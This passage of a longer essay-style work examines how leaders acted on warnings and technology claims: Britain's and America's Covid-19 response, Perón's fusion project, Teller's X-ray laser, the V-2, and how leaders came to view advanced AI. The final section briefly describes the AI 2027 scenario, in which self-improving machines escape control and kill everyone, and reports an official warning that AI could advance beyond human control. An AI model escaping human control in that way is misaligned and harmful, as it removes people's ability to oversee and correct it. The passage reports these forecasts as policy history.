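The scientists lost confidence on Friday 13 March, when SAGE concluded that it had underestimated the number of cases in Britain because the data reaching its modellers were five to seven days old. Two officials from the prime minister's office attended a meeting of the scientists that day. One wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in a notebook, and the other replaced the last two words with an obscenity.

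On the Saturday, Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, and the data scientist Ben Warner went through the problem with Johnson on whiteboards. The existing plan was to slow the epidemic so that its peak stayed within the capacity of the National Health Service. The advisers showed that the expected number of patients was far higher than the number of beds. One of their graphs suggested that, without restrictions, more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors. On Sunday, Cummings told Johnson that Vallance supported the new plan, which was to do whatever would stop the health service collapsing.

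| Date | Who warned | Figure | Request | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | SAGE | 80 per cent infected, 1 per cent of them dead | Planning only | Johnson chaired COBR four days later |
| 5 March | SAGE | No total | Isolation of people with symptoms within one to two weeks | Announced it on 12 March |
| 13 March | SAGE | More cases than expected | Isolation of whole households soon | Announced it on 16 March |
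| 14 March | Cummings and Warner | Over 100,000 deaths in corridors | Much tougher measures | Advised the public on 16 March to avoid non-essential contact |
| 16 March | SAGE | Cases doubling every five to six days | More social distancing as soon as possible | Announced it that day |
| 22 March | Sadiq Khan, mayor of London | "Thousands of people" in danger | A stricter approach and clearer messages | Ordered a lockdown on 23 March |

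The whiteboard session served as a rough independent review. Warner was not an epidemiologist, but he compared two numbers that the official plan had not properly considered together. Johnson changed course within two days of seeing the comparison.

### Twenty-five times in two weeks

An epidemic grows by multiplication, because each new patient can infect others. If nothing slows it:

cases after t days = cases now × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

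Cases that double every three days grow about 25-fold in two weeks (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). Suppose a country has 1,000 cases today and had 500 three days ago. Someone who expects another 500 cases every three days will forecast about 3,300 cases in two weeks, but if cases keep doubling, there will be about 25,000.

| Day | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 5 days | Steady increase of 500 every 3 days |
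|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 8,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| 14 | 25,400 | 7,000 | 3,300 |

Death counts are even more misleading than case counts, because deaths come about three weeks after infection. If 0.9 per cent of infected people die, one death today implies about 110 infections three weeks ago. Infections can double seven more times in those three weeks, so about 14,000 people would catch the virus on the day of that death. A minister who waits for many deaths before acting therefore acts much too late.

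In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested how well Americans understood the growth in coronavirus cases (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). They first asked people to estimate the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. The estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the early days and too low for the later ones. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

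In another study, the researchers told some participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Those participants gave better estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, and forecast the total 15 days ahead. Participants who worked out the total in five three-day steps gave final answers 173 per cent higher than those of participants who guessed in one go. They were also more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

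The effects on support were statistically modest, and the participants were paid volunteers on a website. Earlier research had found the error even among people with mathematical training, so leaders are probably prone to it too. Vallance told the Covid inquiry that Johnson struggled with some scientific concepts and that advisers often had to repeat them.

SAGE's scientists understood exponential growth, but they were late too because they had the wrong doubling time. On 16 March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later it estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days. Cases multiply by seven in two weeks if they double every five days, and by 25 if they double every three. The two rates are hard to tell apart in the first few days when testing is patchy.

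### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Imperial College London published what became the pandemic's best-known projection in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The team adapted a computer model it had built for flu. The model created an artificial population from census data and placed each person in a household and, where appropriate, a school or workplace. The simulated virus then spread through contacts, about a third of them at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere.

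The main assumptions came from early Chinese data. Each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start, with values from 2.0 to 2.6 also tested. About 4.4 per cent of infected people would need hospital treatment, and 30 per cent of those would need critical care. The death rate among all infected people would be 0.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent.

A textbook formula gives a rough check on the size of an uncontrolled epidemic:

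share infected = 1 − e^(−R × share infected)

R is the number of people whom one patient infects at the start of an epidemic. For R = 2.4, the formula gives 88 per cent of the population infected. Imperial's model gave 81 per cent, probably because people in it met the same relatives and colleagues repeatedly, and so met fewer people who could still catch the virus. With no control measures or changes in behaviour, it predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Ferguson and colleagues called this case "unlikely", since people would change their behaviour without government orders. Critics who later treated 510,000 as a failed forecast overlooked this qualification.

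The team's results for milder measures mattered more for policy. Isolating patients, quarantining their households and protecting people over 70 would halve deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but demand would still be eight times the number of beds available even in an emergency. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that countries able to suppress the virus should do so. They warned that suppression might have to last 18 months or more, until a vaccine was ready, and they did not account for economic costs.

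In Britain, policy was already changing when Report 9 was published, although newspapers credited the report with the change in both countries. SAGE had used almost the same total for deaths on 27 February, and the whiteboard meeting took place two days before publication. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, was a member of SAGE, so the government's advisers already knew much of his work. Report 9 describes the modelling as having informed policy "in recent weeks". Imperial's comparison of patient numbers with hospital beds probably helped persuade the government, but the published document mainly explained the change to everyone else.

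In the United States the published figure may have mattered more. Ferguson told The New York Times that his team had given its projections to the White House about a week earlier, and Birx mentioned British modelling when Trump announced the guidelines. But on 24 March Trump was talking of reopening the country by Easter, so the figure had not settled the question for him. On 29 March he extended the guidelines to the end of April. He quoted the projection of 2.2 million deaths and described refrigerated trucks arriving to collect bodies at a hospital in Queens, where he grew up. Yarhi-Milo's theory that vivid impressions move leaders more than indicators do would predict that the trucks mattered at least as much as the model.

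### The Covid inquiry and the 23,000

Britain's public inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decisions in November 2025 as *Module 2 Report*. In her statement on the findings, Hallett described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She found that ministers knew that 80 per cent of people could be infected in the worst case and that the system for testing and tracing was inadequate, yet did not plan for a lockdown. They had relied partly on misleading assurances from the health department that the country was ready.

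The inquiry also criticised individuals, including scientists. Johnson was slow to see the urgency "due to his optimism it would amount to nothing", according to BBC News' *Lockdown could have been avoided*. BBC News reported that Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. Hallett called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread.

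She thought that if ministers had introduced the measures of 16 March earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. But she rejected the criticism that the lockdown itself was wrong, because by 23 March ministers had left themselves no other choice.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* contains its most quoted finding, an estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent. The figure came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Edward Knock and colleagues, who estimated that there would have been 25,600 deaths instead of 48,600. Their range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

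In a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation made two complaints about the inquiry's executive summary. The summary overstated the certainty of the figure by saying that modelling "has established" it. It also described the effect of moving only the lockdown a week earlier, although Ferguson confirmed that he had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March as well. Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, admitted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definite. He maintained that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, a finding he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

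In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have reacted to earlier rules, and that many people were already staying at home before 23 March. Both points are fair. Their complaint that the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal seems mistaken, since *Science Translational Medicine* published Knock's paper in 2021.

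A rough calculation suggests that 23,000 is not wildly high. If infections were doubling every three days, a week's delay would have multiplied them by five, so acting a week earlier would have prevented about 80 per cent of the deaths. Knock's figure of 48 per cent implies only about one doubling in that week.

Other critics object to lockdowns altogether. The economist David Paton (2025) thought the inquiry had ignored the economic, educational and social damage, and cited another economist who called lockdown one of the great policy failures of peacetime. The chart of British deaths by age in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) gives these critics some support, because deaths among people under 45 are too few to see without enlarging it. The 23,000 figure counts only deaths in one wave and none of this damage, so it cannot be used to answer their objection. But the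 damage is also a reason to act early, when milder measures might still work.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Officials in Taiwan and South Korea had less persuading to do, because both places had recently had frightening outbreaks. SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government then built a national command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019 Taiwanese inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. The command centre opened on 20 January, the day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. The vice president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during SARS. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from the virus in 2020.

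MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. Afterwards the government changed the law so that it could quickly approve new tests in an emergency and trace patients through telephone and bank-card records. On 27 January 2020 officials asked about twenty companies to develop tests, and approved the first one eight days later. American laboratories had to wait until 29 February for general permission to use their own tests, after the government's test had turned out to be faulty.

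President Moon Jae-in of South Korea, like Trump and Johnson, underestimated the outbreak. On 13 February he told business leaders that it would soon be over, and within a week a large cluster of cases appeared around a church in Daegu. But the country was already testing thousands of people a day, and new cases fell from about 900 a day at the end of February to around 100 by the middle of March. South Korea recorded about 900 deaths in 2020, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, which has about a third more people.

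The United States had plans based on Bush's 2005 strategy, but plans alone do not provide trained staff with the legal power to start work. South Korea and Taiwan had put much of this in place before the warning arrived, so a leader's optimism did less harm there.

Recent experience was neither sufficient nor necessary, however. SARS also killed 44 people in Canada and led it to create a national public health agency, yet about 15,000 Canadians died of Covid in 2020. New Zealand had no comparable outbreak to learn from, but its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a lockdown on 23 March, when the country had 102 known cases and no deaths. Johnson announced Britain's the same day, after 335 reported deaths. New Zealand's isolation helped, as did Taiwan's control of its borders.

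### Divided advice and poor data

Leaders and their officials have defended themselves mainly by pointing to how little anyone knew. O'Brien said on 11 March that a cover-up in China had "cost the world community two months" (Axios, *Robert O'Brien*, 2020). China had also not accepted an American offer to send doctors. Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that none of his living predecessors had dealt with anything on this scale (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023*, 2023).

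Trump can also fairly claim that his advisers disagreed. On 29 February, four days after Messonnier's warning, Fauci told television viewers that they did not yet need to change their daily habits. Johnson has a different defence, because until the middle of March his advisers Whitty and Vallance agreed that he should wait. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025) records that the two men said they agreed on the vast majority of occasions.

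These arguments excuse some of the delay in March but little of what happened in February. If true cases were four times the estimate and doubling every three days, Britain was six days further into the epidemic than its advisers thought. Bad data can therefore explain about a week of delay, roughly the same delay used to calculate the 23,000 figure. At the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), lawyers for one of the parties did not accept even that explanation, and "emphatically" rejected the idea that the government had been taken by surprise.

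In February, the useful steps were cheap, such as expanding testing and planning for closures. Even if ministers gave the worst case only a one-in-ten chance, the expected loss of about 54,000 lives would easily have justified the expense. Governments were also partly responsible for the poor data, because they had too few tests to find out how far the virus had spread.

The defence can be checked against the autumn of 2020, when data were much better. On 21 September SAGE listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among the measures that ministers should consider immediately, but Johnson did not impose a lockdown until 5 November. The day before SAGE's advice, he had heard from scientists who opposed lockdowns, including Heneghan, so the advice was more divided than in March. But Johnson's notes suggest that the economic cost was a major concern for him. On a briefing paper in late October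 he asked what the country would "ACHIEVE by shrinking the economy" if it might have to do so repeatedly. He understood the warning by then but still doubted that a lockdown was worth the economic cost.

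## When leaders believed in technology that did not work

Unlike Trump and Johnson, who were slow to act on correct warnings, Juan Perón, Ronald Reagan and Adolf Hitler backed technologies that could not do what they expected. Perón's fusion reactor had no physical basis. Reagan's missile defence drew support from a laser that existed mostly on paper. Hitler's V-2 was a real rocket, but it contributed very little to Germany's war effort.

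### Perón and the island laboratory

Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, arrived in Argentina in 1948 with a group of German engineers led by the aircraft designer Kurt Tank, who recommended him to President Perón. Richter convinced Perón that he could obtain energy from controlled fusion for $6 million, according to *Los inicios de la física experimental en la Argentina de Perón (1946-1955)* (Hurtado and Souza, 2019). He proposed to run the reaction behind the hydrogen bomb slowly enough to produce electricity.

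Marzorati (2007) notes in *La política atómica del gobierno peronista* that Ronald Richter had almost no scientific record. Mayo, who was a physics student in Argentina at the time, recalls in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work* (2004) that one of his professors said Richter had once proposed a thesis on "delta rays" coming out of the Earth. Mayo thinks Perón was inclined to believe that any German scientist's project would succeed.

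Argentina had physicists who could have checked the claim, but they and the government distrusted each other. The best known, Enrique Gaviola, had trained in Göttingen and Berlin and had often criticised official policy. Even so, in August 1950 he offered to serve as scientific adviser to the new atomic energy commission, which Perón had created mainly to handle Richter's requests. He apparently never received a reply.

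Richter worked on Huemul, an island in an Andean lake, where the government built him a concrete bunker 40 feet high. All his assistants were foreigners, and he answered to Perón personally. Colonel Enrique González, who ran the commission, wanted him to train Argentine students, but Richter refused, according to Caro and Mariscotti (2023) in *Acerca de los avances en fusión nuclear anunciados recientemente*.

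On 16 February 1951 Richter reported success, and on 24 March Perón told the press that Argentina had produced thermonuclear reactions under controlled conditions. *Proyecto Huemul*, a history page from the fusion project ITER, quotes Perón's promise that energy would be "sold in half-litre bottles, like milk". Within days Perón gave Richter a medal and an honorary doctorate, and cinemas across the country showed the ceremony.

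Time's *Energy of the Pampas* reported about two weeks later that foreign physicists called the discovery "the baloney bomb". They could doubt it without visiting the island, because Richter spoke of temperatures of millions of degrees but said he used no uranium, and an exploding atomic bomb was the only known way to get a large amount of matter that hot. Such heat would also have vaporised any container.

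A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Nuclei repel one another and fuse only if they collide hard enough. Leaving out some smaller terms, the rate of fusion is proportional to:

e^(−3 × (E ÷ 4kT)^(1/3))

E measures the repulsion between two nuclei. It is about 986,000 electronvolts for deuterium, which fuses far more easily than ordinary hydrogen. The term kT is roughly the energy of a particle at temperature T. The physicist Friedwardt Winterberg, in Physics Today's *Ronald Richter, Genius or Nut?*, estimated that the hottest electric arcs Richter would have known about reached some 50,000 degrees, where kT is 4.3 electronvolts. *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy* (Hammett, 2024) gives 200 million degrees for a fusion plasma, where kT is about 17,000 electronvolts. According to the formula, fusion is about 10⁴⁷ times slower at the lower temperature.

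### Balseiro, Bancora and the singing arc

By 1952 González had heard unfavourable opinions from two Argentine physicists, and Perón agreed to let outsiders inspect the island. The government recalled José Balseiro, a 33-year-old physicist, from Manchester for the inspection. Balseiro showed with order-of-magnitude calculations that Richter's method could not work. He also found that Richter had "a surprising lack of knowledge" of the physics his project depended on.

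Mario Bancora, an electrical engineer on the panel, identified the reactor as a "singing arc", a type of device about fifty years old. Luzuriaga (2005) translates the key part of his report in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*. The voltage across an electric arc falls as the current rises, so an arc connected to a suitable circuit can keep the current oscillating, sometimes at an audible frequency. A magnetic field and some hydrogen greatly raise the frequency, and early radio engineers had used this arrangement to transmit over 500 km.

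Richter's evidence for fusion was that his Geiger counters responded, and more so when he added hydrogen. Bancora explained that the arc's ultraviolet light and electrical disturbance set off the counters, and that hydrogen increased the effect by raising the frequency. He then built an arc in his own laboratory and got the same response from a Geiger counter a metre and a half away.

Richter could have run this experiment himself, but apparently never did any follow-up work. Luzuriaga thinks this suggests Richter had deceived himself. Winterberg gives him more credit, arguing that Richter had a new idea for heating the arc with sound waves. In reply, Roederer (2003) finds it hard to say whether Richter was "a clever impostor or a scientific nut".

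A third opinion that October reached the same conclusion as the panel, and the government closed the project on 22 November 1952. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) repeated an unconfirmed report that all three hundred workers had lost their jobs and the police had arrested Richter. A commission that investigated after Perón's fall put the cost at 62.5 million pesos. Mayo repeats a figure of $300 million, which cannot be right because it would make each peso worth nearly five dollars.

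Perón's announcement led to some real research. Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, heard about it from his father and thought it over while skiing in Aspen. He had studied hot interstellar gas for years and wondered whether a magnetic field could hold such a gas. The gas would drift out of a simple ring-shaped field, so he twisted the ring into a figure of eight, which reverses the drift on the second half of the circuit. Spitzer had to explain his physics to get funding. He described the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May 1951, and in July it gave him $50,000 for a year, less than a hundredth of what Richter had asked for. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations* traces the American fusion programme to this episode.

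### Teller's X-ray laser

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He named no technology in the speech, and no single adviser had persuaded him to make the request. He had long disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and in February the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that missile defence was worth reconsidering. Edward Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, had also urged missile defence on him in person in September 1982. Teller's favourite device was the X-ray laser.

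The design, called Excalibur, put a nuclear bomb in space with thin metal rods around it, each aimed at a missile. X-rays from the explosion would turn each rod into hot plasma, whose atoms would emit more X-rays, in step, along the rod. Each rod would fire one narrow beam just before the explosion destroyed it.

The beams had to be extremely narrow. A bomb of 100,000 tons of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ joules. At a distance of 1,000 km, with no rods to focus the energy, a missile would receive:

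4.2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (4π × (10⁶ m)²) ≈ 33 joules per square metre

Sunlight in space delivers that much in about a fortieth of a second. If the rods turned 1 per cent of the bomb's energy into fifty beams, each 100 metres wide at its target, each missile would receive about 10 million joules per square metre. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based missiles, so if one bomb were aimed at all of them, each beam would carry a twenty-eighth as much energy. To do the same damage, the beams would have to be a fifth as wide.

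Livermore, the weapons laboratory Teller had helped to found, tested the laser in underground nuclear explosions. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, compares what the laboratory's scientists told the government. In December 1983, just after one test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who directed the laboratory's weapons design, drafted a letter saying that the laser was not ready and that many physics questions remained. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it.

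A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's arms control adviser, about a brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He suggested that a single module "the size of an executive desk" might shoot down all the Soviet land-based missiles. Nobody had tested this version in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted another letter, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely" and estimating that even the original Excalibur would not reach its intended brightness that century on current funding. Batzel again preferred that he not send it. Woodruff saw Nitze for two hours in February 1985 but left him nothing in writing. He could not get a meeting with the director of the CIA, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed that April.

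Wood's briefing relied partly on test results that Livermore found to be incorrect and revised that summer. Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival laboratory, had suspected that mirrors in the detectors glowed when the X-rays struck them, which would have made the laser look brighter than it was. GAO (1986) denied that the instruments had a "design flaw" but reported that Livermore's own scientists had questioned some of the data and rearranged some of the equipment. If the Los Alamos physicists were right, false detector readings had misled Livermore much as false Geiger counter readings had misled Richter.

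Woodruff's case was weaker than many retellings suggest. In January 1984 he had sent Keyworth his own memorandum describing two of the three disputed measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". GAO's auditors found that the laboratory's official statements, including Woodruff's, resembled most of the claims he objected to, and that Livermore's scientists disagreed about their accuracy. The auditors did not try to determine who was right. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), a congressman demanded that GAO retract the report as biased, and GAO refused.

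The officials who received Teller's and Wood's claims told an Energy Department investigator that nobody had misled them. This is weak evidence, since few officials would want to admit being misled. Livermore's own forecasts gave reason for doubt. Between briefings to a White House panel in June 1982 and February 1983, the laboratory pushed back its target date for Excalibur to reach its intended brightness by a few years.

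Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. He said the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. In 1987 the University of California, which ran Livermore, promised him a suitable job.

That April the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, released a study of laser and particle-beam weapons by a panel that included laser specialists and had access to secret data. The panel concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. It estimated that researchers would need ten years or more to learn whether such weapons could be effective, and said they had not yet confirmed many of the physical ideas behind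 the X-ray laser. The programme's managers called the study too pessimistic, but the government abandoned the X-ray laser within about five years.

### Missile defence as a bargaining chip

Many of Reagan's defenders argue that missile defence was useful whether or not it worked, because Soviet leaders feared it. Some good evidence supports them. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in late 1983 and returned in 1985 to discuss space weapons along with missiles. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine his programme to the laboratory. China's leaders took the programme seriously too, and it helped prompt the research plan that Deng Xiaoping approved in 1986.

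But Reagan refused Gorbachev's condition, and the summit ended without an agreement. The two men signed their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles only after Gorbachev stopped linking it to missile defence. By then Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, were arguing that cheap countermeasures could defeat the American system. The missile defence programme may therefore have helped bring the Soviet Union back to the talks and then prevented the largest deal on offer.

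The argument is also a better defence of the announcement than of Reagan's belief. He seems to have been sincere, since he repeatedly offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union, which would have been odd if he was bluffing. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on the programme in its first ten years.

Nitze supplied the test that the programme had lacked. In a speech on 20 February 1985, less than two weeks after Woodruff's briefing, he said that a defence had to be able to survive an attack and had to satisfy this condition:

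cost of stopping one more warhead < cost of adding one more warhead

Otherwise the Soviet Union could overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. Reagan adopted the condition as policy two years after his speech, but no system his administration studied met it.

### Hitler and the V-2 film

On 7 July 1943 General Walter Dornberger, who ran the German army's rocket programme, and its chief designer, Wernher von Braun, showed Hitler a colour film of a V-2 launch. Dornberger and Albert Speer later said that Hitler had doubted the rocket and that the film won him over completely. He demanded ten-ton warheads and 2,000 rockets a month, and Dornberger had to tell him that neither was possible.

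The programme was under way before the film. Hitler had signed a production order in December 1942, and in May 1943 senior officials had watched test launches of the V-2 and its rival, the V-1 flying bomb, and decided to build both. The film moved the V-2 to the top of the queue for labour and materials.

Anyone at the meeting could have done the calculation that mattered. The planners hoped to build 900 rockets a month, each carrying about 0.9 tonnes of explosive:

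900 × 0.9 ≈ 800 tonnes a month

Britain's bombers dropped an average of about 13,000 tonnes a month in 1943, mostly on Germany, without forcing it out of the war. Even if Hitler had got his impossible 2,000 rockets a month, they would have delivered less than a seventh of that tonnage, and with poor accuracy.

The German army fired about 3,200 V-2s between September 1944 and March 1945, mainly at Antwerp and London. Together they carried less explosive than British bombers dropped on Dortmund in one raid that March. The rockets killed about 2,700 people in London and several thousand more in Belgium. The SS used prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp to build the rockets. About 20,000 of the camp's 60,000 prisoners died, and V-2 production probably killed more people than the rockets did.

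The V-2 was also expensive compared with the V-1. One rocket cost 100,000 marks in January 1944 and still cost 50,000 by March 1945, while a flying bomb with a similar warhead cost about 5,000. British guns and fighters shot down many V-1s, and Dornberger could argue that no defence could stop a rocket. But about one V-1 in four reached London, so four of them, costing 20,000 marks, could deliver about as much explosive as one V-2 for less than half the rocket's lowest price.

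Dornberger and von Braun were right that large rockets would work, and the Soviet R-7 later showed how important they could be. But the R-7 carried a nuclear warhead, which made up for its poor accuracy. Hitler overestimated what a ton of ordinary explosive could do.

### What separates the true beliefs from the false ones

The table compares these cases with two in which leaders were right.

| Case | Independent sources | Review before large spending | Test that could fail | Adviser's stake |
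|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 1935 | One laboratory, plus an earlier Post Office report | Brief, by scientists who were not radio specialists | The Daventry flight, though a failure would not have counted | High |
| Uranium bomb, 1941 | Several British universities, then American reviewers | More than a year of checking by the MAUD Committee | Measurements of the cross-section | Mixed |
| Fusion on Huemul, 1949 | None | None | None until Bancora's in 1952 | High |
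| X-ray laser, 1983 | One laboratory | White House panels heard the laboratory's own forecasts | Nuclear tests with doubtful instruments | High |
| V-2, 1943 | The army's own engineers | Officials compared it with the V-1 | Launches, which tested flight but not military value | High |

The clearest difference between the technologies that worked and those that did not is whether competent, independent reviewers who were free to say no examined the claim before the large spending began. The MAUD review of the atomic bomb came before that spending, but Perón's reviewers arrived three years after he had committed himself, and the American Physical Society reported four years after Reagan's missile defense speech. Counting independent sources separates the cases in much the same way, since people who check a claim properly become sources themselves.

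Radar does not fit this pattern well, because its review was weak. But Dowding risked only £10,000 at first, and spending in stages can partly make up for a weak review.

A test helps only if it could show that the leader's particular hope is false. A test launch could not have shown whether the V-2 would hurt Britain enough, and Richter's Geiger counters would have clicked whether or not any hydrogen had fused.

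An adviser's personal stake in a technology is a poor guide to whether it will work. Watson-Watt's laboratory stood to gain as much from radar, which worked, as Livermore did from the X-ray laser, which did not. Lindemann was just as attached to the projects that Tizard's committee ranked below radar. Teller was right about the hydrogen bomb and wrong about the X-ray laser thirty-five years later, though his enthusiasm and interests were much the same. Advisers who fight for an idea nearly always have a stake in it, so a leader needs someone else to check it.

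Fame, access and vivid displays do even less to separate true claims from false ones. The odds that a claim is true should change like this when a leader notices some feature of it:

new odds = old odds × (share of true claims with the feature ÷ share of false claims with it)

Teller was nearly as famous as Einstein among American officials, and both Richter and Sachs had direct access to a president. A Geiger counter clicked for both Mao's uranium and Richter's arc. Features that appear about as often with true claims as with false ones may be very persuasive, but they don't change the odds that a claim is true. Five cases are far too few to measure how often each feature appears in each group, and all five are famous, but the two groups differ greatly in how leaders checked the claims.

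Calculating the value of a long shot would not have saved Perón either. If cheap, unlimited energy was worth $6 billion to Argentina, then a one-in-a-thousand chance justified spending $6 million on Richter. The same kind of reasoning had rightly persuaded Churchill to back the uranium bomb. It can justify almost any promise if the promise is large enough, so a leader also needs to ask what it would cost to find out more first. A check is worth buying when:

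cost of the check < chance that it exposes a false claim × money saved by stopping

If Perón had thought Richter was as likely to be right as wrong, a reliable check before construction would have been worth up to $3 million. Bancora's check needed only an electric arc, an oscilloscope and a Geiger counter, and Gaviola had already offered to help.

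## How national leaders came to take advanced AI seriously

Perón funded Richter's reactor before anyone independent had examined it. Britain, by contrast, has had a government body that tests claims about artificial intelligence since November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government founded what is now the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 the institute's directors warned a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance beyond human control, and he repeated the warning to Parliament the next day. Leaders in Washington and Beijing formed their views of AI in quite different ways.

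### Sunak and Biden in 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a political subject. Sunak's government announced a £100 million AI taskforce the following April. On 24 May 2023 he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Because the taskforce had been announced a month earlier, the laboratory heads probably had more effect on what Sunak was willing to say in public than on his government's first funding. In a speech that October, he warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, though he told people not to lose sleep over it.

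Sunak then held a summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, though no law required them to. Sunak had argued that a government could not write sensible laws about something it did not yet fully understand.

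Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden had also seen a chatbot's poetry, fake pictures of himself and his dog, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

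The evidence that the film influenced Biden is much thinner than the evidence that *WarGames* influenced Reagan. Biden had already joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies on 4 May, ten weeks before the film opened, and nobody has traced any question he asked or order he gave to the screening. His executive order on AI required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

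### Trump, Vance and the race with China

The next day Trump stood beside Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. A week later a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused share prices to fall, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. His administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

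Trump sometimes sounded worried. While campaigning in June 2024, he told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was a superpower but also alarming, and talked about convincing fakes. In September 2025 he told the United Nations that AI could be one of the great things ever but also dangerous. But his most prominent sources on AI that year were investors and executives, such as David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became his AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that forecasts of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves its competitors behind, had proved wrong.

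Vice President J. D. Vance had read one of those forecasts, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, an American company automates its own AI research, a Chinese rival steals a model, and machines far more capable than people exist by the end of 2027. The story has one ending in which the Americans race on and the machines kill everyone, and another in which they slow down and people keep control.

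Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. He had taken in both the scenario's warning about AI and its account of a race with China, and the race gave him a reason not to act on the warning. Truman's advisers had reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

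Vance's reading led to no known policy. In February 2025, before *AI 2027* appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The July strategy included plans to test the most powerful models for national security risks, but most of it was about building AI faster. Vance paid attention to the forecast and may have half believed it, but he remained committed to the AI race.

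### The Politburo's lecture

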